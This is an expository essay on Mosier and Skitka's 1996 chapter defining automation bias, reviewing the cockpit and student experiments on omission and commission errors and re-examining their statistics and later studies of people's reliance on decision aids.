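# Mosier and Skitka's 1996 chapter on automation bias in decision aids

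## The chapter and the cockpit research behind it

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with a computerised aid to use its cues as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. A pilot may stop looking for faults because the warning panel is dark, or shut down an engine because the panel shows a fire, without reading the engine's gauges. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the idea in a twenty-page book chapter from 1996, "Human decision makers and automated decision aids: made for each other?" They divided the resulting errors into omission (missing a problem because the aid did not report it) and commission (following a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence). The chapter belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and most of the research behind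 it took place in aircraft simulators.

### The authors and the book

Mosier, who studied pilots, worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California through the San Jose State University Foundation and later moved to San Francisco State University. Skitka, a social psychologist, ran a research group at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Automation*, her final report to NASA on experiments the agency had supported, describes the group as working in close collaboration with Mosier. The two continued to work together for years. Skitka was still in Chicago and Mosier was in San Francisco in 2000, when Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* reported one of their later experiments to the avionics trade.

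Mosier and Skitka's chapter fills pages 201 to 220 of *Automation and Human Performance*, edited by Raja Parasuraman and Mustapha Mouloua, in the part on assessing human performance. The book covers aircraft as well as diagnostic and surgical aids, drivers' navigation displays and systems for air-traffic controllers. Parasuraman and Mouloua wanted to connect research that was scattered across these separate domains and to bring more theory into the field. The chapter suited that plan well because it applied an idea from the psychology of judgment to flight crews.

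Lawrence Erlbaum published the book in 1996, and Chaparro (1997) assessed it in *Book Review*, in the journal *Contemporary Psychology*. Much later, an electronic reissue came out with its own digital identifier, and library databases picked up the new date. The University of Central Florida's repository lists the volume as Parasuraman and Mouloua (2018), *Automation And Human Performance*, published on 1 January 2018. Some recent papers therefore cite the 1996 chapter as "Mosier and Skitka (2018)".

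### Decision aids in the airliner

An automated decision aid monitors a situation, reports events or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. An autopilot is not a decision aid, because it moves the controls itself.

Airliners had many decision aids by the early 1990s. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, sorted them by generation of aircraft. The Boeing 727 and the first 747s had malfunction alerts and a configuration warning, which sounds if the crew has set up the aircraft wrongly, for instance by starting a take-off with the flaps in. The 757 and 767 generation added computer screens, a moving map, a collision-avoidance system, a single display for alerts, and a flight management computer that could follow a programmed route from take-off to landing. The next generation, which includes the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 777, added wind-shear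 displays and electronic checklists.

The ground proximity warning system shows why airlines and regulators wanted such aids. It sounds an alarm when it senses that the aircraft is getting too close to terrain, but the crew has to make the aircraft climb. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a review for NASA, found that accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground declined sharply after the system was introduced in airliners in 1975. That success helped persuade the US Congress to require wind-shear alerts and collision-avoidance equipment, which were also advisory.

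The argument for this equipment was that people make errors. Billings called human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents, and thought the most important thing automation could do was make flying more resistant to errors and more tolerant of them. Skitka wrote that employers in many fields had introduced decision aids with the explicit goal of reducing human error. On the whole, the equipment seemed to work. When Billings wrote, highly automated airliners with two pilots instead of three had been flying for ten years, and US accident rates had held steady or fallen over that time.

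### The pilot as monitor

Handing tasks to machines changes what the person has left to do. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry were among the first researchers to emphasize this. Around 1980, they worried that a pilot who mostly watches might not notice a failure, might not take over by hand in time, or might no longer have the skill to do so.

Monitoring automation is also harder than it sounds. Mosier's example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. Investigators believed that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the flight control unit was in a different mode, in which the same setting, "–33", commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate into a mountain. The two set-ups look very much alike and nothing had broken, so a pilot could catch the mistake only by comparing the setting with the mode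 and with what the aircraft was doing.

Billings also had evidence of a different problem, more directly relevant to Mosier and Skitka's idea. Airlines had installed altitude alerts and configuration warnings as backups in case a crew missed a step. Incident reports suggested that after long periods of dependable service, these backups had become the primary alerts. Billings pointed to two take-off accidents, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas. In both, the crew apparently missed the check of the aircraft's configuration, and the automatic warning failed to sound.

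Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew's own check misses a wrong flap setting one time in a hundred, and that the warning horn fails one time in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, a wrong setting gets past both one time in 100,000. If the crew stops checking because the horn is there, a wrong setting gets through one time in a thousand, a hundred times as often as the designers expected. That is still a tenth as often as when the crew checked and had no horn, so accident rates can improve while people get worse at catching the errors that remain.

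It is not certain that this is what happened at Detroit and Dallas. Billings wrote only that reliable automation "may have affected" the crews' mindset and behaviour. He was right to be careful, because crews can skip a check for many reasons, and an accident report includes no comparison with a second crew flying the same aircraft without a horn.

### Vigilance, complacency and heuristics

Human factors researchers already had words for part of this. Vigilance is sustained attention to the sources of information in which a problem might appear. For a pilot that largely means scanning instruments which nearly always read normal. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than the situation requires. The end of that definition matters, because it is perfectly sensible to look less often at a gauge that hardly ever moves, and so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency.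 One would first have to work out how often a careful pilot would have looked. (The experiments on complacency come into the later history of Mosier and Skitka's idea.)

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually works, but errs in predictable conditions. Mosier and Skitka borrowed the term from research on judgment to describe how people use decision aids. Following an aid takes little effort, and most of the time the aid is right. Skitka compared indiscriminate reliance on automation with the inappropriate use of any other heuristic, because both lead to errors. With an aid, the errors predictably occur when it misses something or gets something wrong. She concluded that equipment meant to remove human error might instead create new kinds of it.

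The two ideas overlap, but complacency concerns how often a person looks, while a heuristic concerns how they decide. A heuristic can therefore also cover an alert pilot who hears an alarm and does what it calls for without checking anything else.

### The electronic checklist experiment

Mosier had observed that kind of pilot in a simulator four years before the chapter appeared. The experiment tested checklists, the written steps that crews run through before take-off, before landing and in emergencies. US accident investigators had cited misuse of checklists in several crashes of the period, and an electronic version that kept track of skipped items looked like an obvious remedy.

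Researchers at NASA Ames built two electronic checklists and installed them in the centre's Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator, as Degani and Palmer (1991) described in *Electronic checklists*. The "manual-sensed" version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the "automatic-sensed" version marked items as complete without acknowledgement. A paper checklist served as the control. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg short-haul trip, and Degani and Palmer found evidence of a possible drawback to a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring.

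In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani studied how crews responded to a simulated engine fire when the electronic checklist gave the wrong advice about which engine to shut down. They compared two types of electronic checklist with the paper one, and crews who performed the steps from memory with crews who worked from the list. According to figures repeated in later papers, 75% of pilots with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the traditional one.

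Those percentages may come from very few crews. The 1992 paper shares two authors with the 1991 paper and also compares two electronic checklists with a paper control, so it very probably draws on the same simulation. If it does, and if the twelve crews were split evenly, each checklist had four crews, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. (The "pilots" in the later papers would then be crews deciding together.) A gap at least that wide, in either direction, would turn up about half the time even if the type of checklist made no difference (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.49). The result was a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that automation triples the rate of wrong shutdowns. The 25% also shows that people can make the same mistake with a paper checklist.

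In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani worried about making checklist procedures "more automatic", by which they meant two things. A crew could run through the steps from memory, or it could trust the checklist's indication of a system's state without checking the system itself. They argued that either habit "will discourage information gathering" and may lead to dangerous errors. They were concerned that crews would fail to check the instruments, and a computer was only one possible cause.

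### Where the term came from

The second of those two habits is automation bias, though not under that name. The term's origin is less clear. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, who later studied why people rely on automated aids, credited the 1996 chapter with coining it. But Mosier and Skitka were already writing about the same errors in 1994, so they may have named them before the chapter appeared.

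Skitka's report to NASA also suggests that the work began around the middle of the 1990s. She wrote there that her group and Mosier had spent "the last four years" on the phenomena "we have been referring to as 'automation bias.'" The report probably dates from near the end of the decade, because its first experiment, in which 80 students did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid, closely matches the one that Aviation Today covered as recent news in March 2000. In the abstract of *Automation Bias*, their 1998 paper on an experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues still called automation bias "a recently documented factor".

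This evidence makes it very likely that the group came up with the name themselves and settled on it between 1994 and 1996. It does not show that they first used it in the chapter, since they may have used it earlier in print or in speech. A writer can safely credit Mosier and Skitka (1996) with defining automation bias. "Coined" may well be right too, but that depends on whether the term appears in anything they wrote before.

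## The definition and the two kinds of error

Mosier and Skitka (1996, p. 205) defined automation bias as a tendency to use an aid's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue can be a message, an alarm, a recommended step or the aid's silence.

The word "replacement" is important because it excludes from the definition cases where a cue prompts someone to look, such as when a pilot hears an alarm and then reads the gauges.

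The definition describes a tendency, so someone who never checks an aid shows automation bias even if the aid is always right and they make no errors. In the abstract of their 1998 paper on airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues kept almost the same wording but applied the term to the omission and commission errors that result from this tendency. The difference affects measurement, because a researcher who counts errors detects the tendency only when the aid fails.

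Later writers have mixed up the two works. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring algorithms, quotes a longer definition that covers both kinds of error. It cites page 205 but credits the 1998 paper, in a reprint that runs from page 271 to page 288. The short definition is safer to attribute to the chapter.

### One error of each kind

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper on the ethics of automation bias, gives an example of an omission error. An airliner on autopilot starts to drift from its planned altitude, but the alert that should sound does not. The pilot could see the discrepancy by comparing the altimeter with the flight plan, but takes the silence to mean that all is well, does not make the comparison, and lets the drift continue.

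Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues observed commission errors in a flight simulator. Pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the researchers programmed the crew-alerting display to announce an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots' preparation had included a reminder that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut the engine down when the false message appeared. In a real aircraft, they would have lost the thrust of a healthy engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

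Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, wrote that people who make commission errors, such as that engine shutdown, may not have looked for other information, or may have discounted it because the computer had given a cue. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, argued that researchers should distinguish the two. Following the aid without checking other information resembles complacency, while following it despite seeing contradictory information is a biased decision in the strict sense. Jovchevski and colleagues call these "weak" and "strong" automation bias, and think that weak bias is plausibly negligence while strong bias is undue deference to a machine. Either can lead to the same engine shutdown, so counting shutdowns cannot distinguish them.

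Omission errors present a similar difficulty. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) linked the two kinds of error to Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. A person complies by acting on a warning, and relies by doing nothing because the system indicates that all is well. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors. A pilot who would have missed the altitude drift even without the aid has not relied on it in this sense, but an observer who sees only the miss cannot tell whether the pilot relied on the aid.

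### Why other evidence must be available

If the five other indicators in the engine-fire case were broken and the pilot knew it, shutting down the engine in response to the false message would be a reasonable decision with an unlucky result. The pilot would have had nothing to check, so the message would not have replaced any checking.

Jovchevski and colleagues make the availability of contrary evidence part of the concept. They compare two pilots who follow the same faulty navigation instruction, one with visible discrepancies on the flight instruments and one with no contrary evidence, and count only the first as a case of automation bias. Mosier and Skitka's definition does not state this condition, but "replacement" is hard to make sense of without it. The condition is also useful in practice because researchers cannot observe a mental shortcut directly and have to infer it from a person's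 failure to use available evidence.

Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors by people whose workload was so unreasonable that they could not have checked the evidence. That seems fair as a rule about blame, but it is awkward for deciding which errors count as automation bias, because busy people have the most to gain from a shortcut and someone has to decide how busy is too busy. A better test of whether the evidence was available is to give people without an aid the same workload and see whether they find it.

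### The experiment with 80 students

Skitka described such a test as the first study in her final report to NASA, and published it with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates, working one at a time, did a simulated flying task on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, another when a single gauge went into its red zone, and a reset button when several gauges did so together. After ten seconds in the red, a gauge returned to normal by itself and they could no longer respond.

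The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, included 100 of these events, or about one every 40 seconds. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the map and the gauges. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that all the other instruments were always accurate.

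The aid handled 88 events correctly. It failed to report six, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. A student made an omission error by not responding at all to an unreported event. Pressing the wrong button did not count, since the student had evidently noticed something. A student made a commission error by following a wrong instruction.

Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for unaided students. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, far more than chance would produce, and it resolves both of the earlier worries about omission errors. The unaided students were doing the same joystick task and still caught 97% of these events, so the evidence was available in practice as well as in principle. If the aided students would have missed only 0.18 events on their own, more than nine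 in ten of their misses were due to the aid, though the comparison cannot show which ones.

Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in the analysis, nine followed all six, nine followed five, and only one followed none.

It would be natural to suppose that these students believed the aid was nearly perfect, but they underrated it. It was 94% reliable both in reporting events and in giving correct instructions, by Skitka's reckoning, and on average they put each figure at about 82%. Nor did they put the attention they saved into flying, since their joystick tracking was not significantly better than the unaided group's. They rated the work as equally difficult, too. (Their errors did correlate with some of their beliefs about the aid, which matters for explaining why people rely on one.)

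### Gains and losses

The aid also helped students on the 88 events it handled correctly. Aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses on those events, and unaided students averaged 71.85. Over all 100 events, the averages were 88.67 and 83.68. The table below is calculated from these means, which Skitka published. Subtracting the 88-event means from the 100-event means gives the results for the 12 events on which the aid failed.

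| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 not reported | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6.0 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

With the aid, the students gave 11.18 more correct responses where it worked and about 6.19 fewer where it failed, for a net gain of 4.99.

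Skitka remarked that the aided students performed almost exactly at the level of the aid, which was right on 88% of events. A student who copied the aid every time would also have scored 88%. But for every 100 events, the actual students were wrong on about five of the 88 where the aid was right, and right on between five and six of the 12 where it was wrong. These differences nearly cancel, so the similar totals are weak evidence of how closely anyone followed the aid.

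How often could the aid fail before it stopped being worth having? Each event it handled correctly added 11.18/88, or about 0.127, correct responses. Each event it got wrong took away 6.19/12, or about 0.516. If *f* is the share of events on which the aid fails, and every error costs the same, then the gain disappears when

0.127 × (1 − *f*) = 0.516 × *f*

which gives an *f* of about 0.20. The students would have done as well without an aid that failed on 20% of events. The kind of failure matters as well. An aid whose only fault was silence could fail on about 25% of events before the gain disappeared, but one whose only fault was wrong instructions would reach that point at about 16%.

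Some cockpit errors are more harmful than others. At the experiment's 12% failure rate, the gain from the aid disappears if an error made when the aid fails is about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error (11.18/6.19). It could easily be that much worse if the aid tends to fail in unusual and dangerous situations. But a real warning system should fail much less often than this one did. With one failure per thousand events and the same behaviour from its users, an error made when the aid fails would have to be about 250 times as harmful as an ordinary one for the gain to disappear.

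The break-even points rest on the large assumption that people behave the same way however often their aid fails. People whose aid fails one time in five will probably learn to check it, and people whose aid fails one time in a thousand may stop checking altogether. The break-even points describe these students using this aid, and suggest that the benefit was real but not very robust.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Unaided students caught 97% of the six unreported events but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 others, although both sets contained the same kinds of event. This is probably because any button press counted as catching an unreported event, while only the right button counted on the rest. The totals in the table seem to include this difference, because 3.56 and 2.08 add up to 5.64, exactly the difference between the aided students' 88.67 and their 83.03. With one rule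 for all 100 events, the loss might be somewhat larger or smaller.

### Two discrepancies in the published accounts

Skitka gave the aided students' accuracy on the six unreported events as 65%, both in her discussion of the results and in the abstract. That figure is inconsistent with her own mean of 2.44 missed events, which amounts to a 59% response rate. Accuracy could not have been higher than 59%, because a wrong button press did not count as a miss.

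The 65% looks like a mistake, because aided students followed wrong instructions at that rate (3.92 out of six). Aviation Today, which covered the published article, reported that students with the aid missed 41% of unreported events and followed about 65% of wrong instructions. Both figures agree with the means in the NASA report, so 59% is very probably correct, though it is worth confirming in the 1999 article before using it.

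In the abstract of the 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that students without the aid "out-performed" those with it "on a monitoring task", but over all 100 events in the NASA report, the students with the aid did better. Most likely, "monitoring task" refers only to the events that the aid failed to report, which would make the two statements compatible. Alberdi and colleagues, reviewing the group's experiments, also wrote that people with an aid gave more correct responses when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the students would have been better off without the aid. Aviation Today's readers would have had the same impression, since its article left out the overall gain. The results section of the 1999 article is worth checking before citing the article for either claim.

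### The missing baseline for commission errors

The omission result is convincing because students with the aid were compared with students without it. No such comparison is possible for commission errors, because unaided students received no instructions and so could not follow a wrong one. Skitka acknowledged this and offered the figure of 3.92 only to describe how common such errors are.

Judging by the totals, unaided students got credit for nearly all of the six events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction. They may well have deserved it, but nobody had advised them to do the wrong thing. So more than 60% of the measured loss with the aid (about 3.9 of 6.19 responses) comes from comparing students who received bad advice with students who received none. This comparison fairly measures how much the aid hurt its users' performance, but it cannot show that they followed the advice because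 it came from a computer.

To find out whether people follow wrong instructions because they come from an automated aid, an experimenter would have to give a comparison group the same instructions from a person or on paper. Some pilots in the 1992 experiment reportedly shut down the wrong engine with a paper checklist too, so some of the students' 3.92 errors may have come from a general habit of following instructions.

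## Why people rely on the aid: three explanations and their tests

The 80-student experiment showed that an aid can make people miss things, but the reason is harder to establish. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues attributed three explanations to Mosier and Skitka's chapter. People may rely on an aid because it saves mental effort, because they treat the computer as an authority, or because they hand over responsibility to it.

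According to the effort explanation (the "cognitive miser" hypothesis), a pilot who sees a false engine-fire message accepts it because reading five other indicators takes effort. If so, errors should increase when checking is harder, and the remedy is to make checking easier, for instance by putting the gauges next to the message. The explanation isn't specific to machines. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to use a human helper's answers as a shortcut in the same way.

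The authority explanation is that the pilot thinks the computer knows better, and so might believe its message even after reading the gauges. If so, errors should increase with trust in the aid, and people should give advice more weight when they think it comes from a computer. The obvious remedy is to show users how often the aid fails.

According to the responsibility explanation, people rely on the aid as they would on a team-mate. People often do less when somebody else shares the job, so a pilot leaves the monitoring to the warning panel. The remedy is accountability, which means that people expect to have to justify their performance to others.

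All three explanations could apply to the same pilot. They also partly depend on each other, because people wouldn't rely on an aid to save effort if they thought it was useless.

### What the students believed

After the last trial of the 80-student experiment, Skitka asked the students to rate statements about the aid, then correlated the ratings of 39 aided students with their errors. Students who agreed that the aid had helped them respond more accurately made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.59). So did students who agreed that it had let them "off-load responsibility" (.44 and .66).

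These figures fit the authority and responsibility explanations about equally well. With only 39 students, the 95% confidence intervals run from about .43 to .81 for the .66 and from .34 to .76 for the .59. The study barely tested the effort explanation, because its questions about effort asked how hard students had tried to track the target and respond quickly, and did not mention checking the aid.

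Skitka also had the students estimate the percentage of events that the aid missed or got wrong. Her table correlates these estimates with the students' own errors, and all four correlations are negative, from −.28 to −.44, which means that the students who thought the aid failed most often made the fewest errors. Yet she wrote that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest errors, and called the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". Her sentence could be right only if the table's labels are wrong. A slip in the sentence is much more likely, because the contradiction then disappears and students who thought well of the aid made more errors on every measure.

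The students answered these questions after using the aid, so their errors could have affected the trust they reported. Students who caught the aid's mistakes had reason to give a higher estimate of its failures, while those who followed a wrong instruction without noticing could sincerely report that the aid had helped. This would produce much the same correlations as trust causing the errors.

### Making people answerable

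An experimenter can get around this problem by changing how accountable people are. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried accountability as a remedy in a simulated cockpit with two sample populations. Subjects who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. The wording doesn't make clear how much of the difference came from the experimenters' instructions and how much from the subjects' own attitudes.

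With airline pilots, the two came apart. In their 1998 paper, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied the accountability demands on pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Looking through the data afterwards, they did find that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it, and less likely to make errors. But a conscientious pilot may both check the gauges and say that they feel accountable. The comparison that the researchers controlled is the better test of the remedy, and there the remedy failed. (Perhaps airline pilots already expect to answer for their flying, and an experimenter can add little to that.)

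Accountability may work better on students. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. This is consistent with accountable students checking more, although the comparison does not measure checking directly.

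When the pilots in the 1998 experiment described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" absent cues that they would have expected to see. A pilot's own account is therefore poor evidence of what the pilot checked. It is also hard to tell whether those pilots never looked and filled in the gap later, or looked and saw what the message had led them to expect.

### A partner, an order and a warning

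Skitka had reasons to doubt that an airliner's two pilots would each catch what the other misses. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. In one earlier experiment, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

She gave 144 students a shorter version of the monitoring task, again with six unreported events and six wrong instructions. They formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In a pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch and also did multiplication problems. Crews with normal training learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the map and gauges. Other crews learned that they *must* verify them. The rest got the same order and an explanation of omission and commission errors and how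 to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events, and having a partner, the training and the prompt made no significant difference. If two people watch independently and each misses 31% of such events (1.85 out of six), both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and a pair will average fewer than 0.6 misses. With 48 crews in each group, the experiment should have detected a drop that large. So the partners were not acting as independent watchers, though the co-pilot's multiplication problems may explain this just as well as social loafing does.

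The crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The partner and the prompt again had no significant effect, but training did. Crews that had learned about the errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for crews with normal training and 3.31 for crews that were only told to verify. In the abstract of the published article, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise wrote that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

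The statistics in the report to NASA make the effect of training look more certain than it is. Skitka reported an *F* statistic of 12.80, but her means and standard deviations, with 32 crews per group, give an *F* of about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03). Somebody may have copied the wrong number, since 12.80 is close to the between-groups mean square, an intermediate step in calculating *F*. On the recalculated figures, explaining the errors still works better than normal training, but its advantage over simply ordering crews to verify, which Skitka also reported as significant, could well be due to chance. The published article may have corrected this, so anyone citing the comparison should check it.

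A warning might help with commission errors only because a wrong instruction gives the student an occasion to remember the warning and look at the gauge. When the aid fails to report an event, nothing prompts the student to check, so catching it requires constant scanning, the work that the aid seemed to make unnecessary. On this reading, omission errors happen largely because scanning takes effort, and telling people about the errors does not reduce that effort.

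### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Skitka designed three studies to find out whether people who make commission errors fail to check the gauges, or check them and believe the computer anyway. She used written scenarios that gave students the computer's message and the gauge readings together, so they didn't have to look for either.

In the aircraft scenario, the pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Seventy students each chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this story, which varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (90%, 80% or 50% in the description of the procedure). Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. Since the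 versions balanced the two sources, a preference for computers would have produced a positive average. The average was 0.01, compared with −0.01 for 69 students given a scenario about an overheating car and 0.04 for 61 students given one about a nuclear reactor. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

Skitka concluded that people do not discount other information when they have it, and that they made commission errors in the flying task because they failed to look at it. She found this encouraging because designers can influence where people look, while an inherent tendency to discount gauges would be very hard to correct.

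The scenarios are good evidence against that kind of contempt, but much weaker evidence against the authority explanation, because students were told exactly how reliable each source was. Under the authority explanation, people assume the computer is more reliable without being told. There is some sign that they do. Dzindolet and colleagues describe students who were about to search 200 photographs for a camouflaged soldier, with help they knew was imperfect. The students expected a computer to make about 14 errors and a previous participant about 46.

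Students in the car and reactor scenarios did show a bias, but it was toward action. In each scenario, one source indicated that the machine should be stopped, while the other indicated that nothing was wrong. The reactor students followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it indicated a shutdown, but in only about 31% when the gauges did (converted from average scores of .36 and −.38). They preferred shutting down more strongly when mistakenly keeping the reactor running could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop only if they were in a safe neighbourhood.

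Skitka recognised that this matters for the earlier experiments. The aid in her flying task always prompted people to do something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or something else. A student who pressed the button may have thought acting was safer than doing nothing, and might have reacted the same way to a gauge. Some of the commission errors she had counted as automation bias may therefore have had little to do with automation.

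Manzey and colleagues later tested the question more directly by recording what people opened on screen before they followed bad advice. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on particular readings, which stayed visible for ten seconds. The aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of 42 students followed it. Of 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard.

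If commission errors came simply from failing to look, most of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis should have skipped some of the readings they needed. Only seven did, and the other 11 opened them all. As a group, though, the 18 spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down.

In a second experiment, researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven of 88 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything, and four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Three of the four with faulty recall said that a nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much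 lower. These errors look a lot like the pilots' memories of cues that were not there, but we know from the computer's log that these students had looked.

So Skitka was right that people rarely weigh the evidence and reject it. But besides failing to look, people can look without taking anything in. Her scenarios could not have revealed this, since the students had to show that they understood the conflict before they made any choices. It also makes her proposed remedy less promising, because putting the gauges next to the message brings them into a pilot's view, but on Manzey's evidence the pilot may still not take in the readings.

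Students in Manzey's first experiment checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more effort, as the effort explanation predicts. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 91.1% when verification was most complicated.

### When the aid answers first

Dzindolet and colleagues turned the three explanations into a framework for predicting when people rely on automation too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). The shortcut makes people more likely to rely on the aid. Trust depends on whether people think the aid is better than they are, and people tend to overrate themselves. Motivation depends on whether people feel their effort is needed and whether success is worth the trouble. The framework can therefore explain why soldiers switch their equipment off, which automation bias alone cannot.

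For evidence that the shortcut exists, Dzindolet and colleagues compared two sets of experiments with the soldier photographs. Each picture appeared for about three-quarters of a second. In one experiment, students saw the aid's answer, "present" or "absent", before giving their own. Using signal detection theory, the researchers estimated an error rate of .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right, and concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

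In the other set, students answered first and saw the aid's answer afterwards. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen pictures. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred that people over-rely on an aid when it answers first and gives them a shortcut, and underuse it when that shortcut is removed.

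I doubt that the comparison supports this. The two sets of experiments differ in what they measure as well as in timing. One measures answers to each picture, and the other measures a single bet on whose answers should count. Some students chose their own answers because it seemed fairer to be paid for their own work, a reason unrelated to how they would use the aid on a difficult picture.

The figures of .27 and .13 do not establish misuse either. A student might see 60% of the pictures clearly, have no idea about the other 40%, and follow a 75% reliable aid on those. This raises the student's accuracy from 80% (with guessing) to 90%. Yet the student errs on 40% of the pictures where the aid is wrong and on none where it is right. By Dzindolet's measure, that is a great deal of misuse and no disuse, even though the student could not have used the aid better. Anyone who benefits from an imperfect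 aid will tend to show the same pattern.

A more telling result is that students relied no more on a 90% reliable aid than on a 60% reliable one. That suggests a shortcut, or at least poor judgement about when to take it. To test whether the order of answers matters, an experimenter would need to keep the pictures, the aid and the payment the same, let everyone give a final answer to each picture, and vary only the point at which the aid's answer appears.

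### How much belief in the computer explains

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak bias (not consulting contrary evidence) from strong bias (overriding it), a distinction that corresponds fairly well to Skitka's question. Manzey's inattentive students don't fit neatly into either category. They tried to verify the diagnosis, so their bias was not weak, but they never took in the evidence they would have had to override for it to be strong.

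One objection is that strong bias may be sensible. A person who follows the aid despite seeing contrary evidence may be unsure of their own judgement and have found the system reliable before. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved accuracy in 29 cases and turned a correct assessment into a wrong one in 38.

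Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, which seems premature. The experts could not know in advance which changes would turn out badly, so judging each case by its result mistakes bad luck for bias. A split of 38 to 29 is also well within what chance would produce if deferring helped as often as it hurt.

Their better example is a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which players looked at a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Of the players who had judged the partner very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The 80-student experiment lacked such a comparison, and this result favours the authority explanation.

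Skitka's group had an answer to this in a 2000 article that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss. The group had found that belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer against contrary information, but only when all the information was easy to get. When it took effort to obtain, this belief correlated relatively weakly with commission errors, and vigilance mattered far more. The trust game fits that account because the players already had the evidence in front of them, whereas a pilot has to look for it among the instruments.

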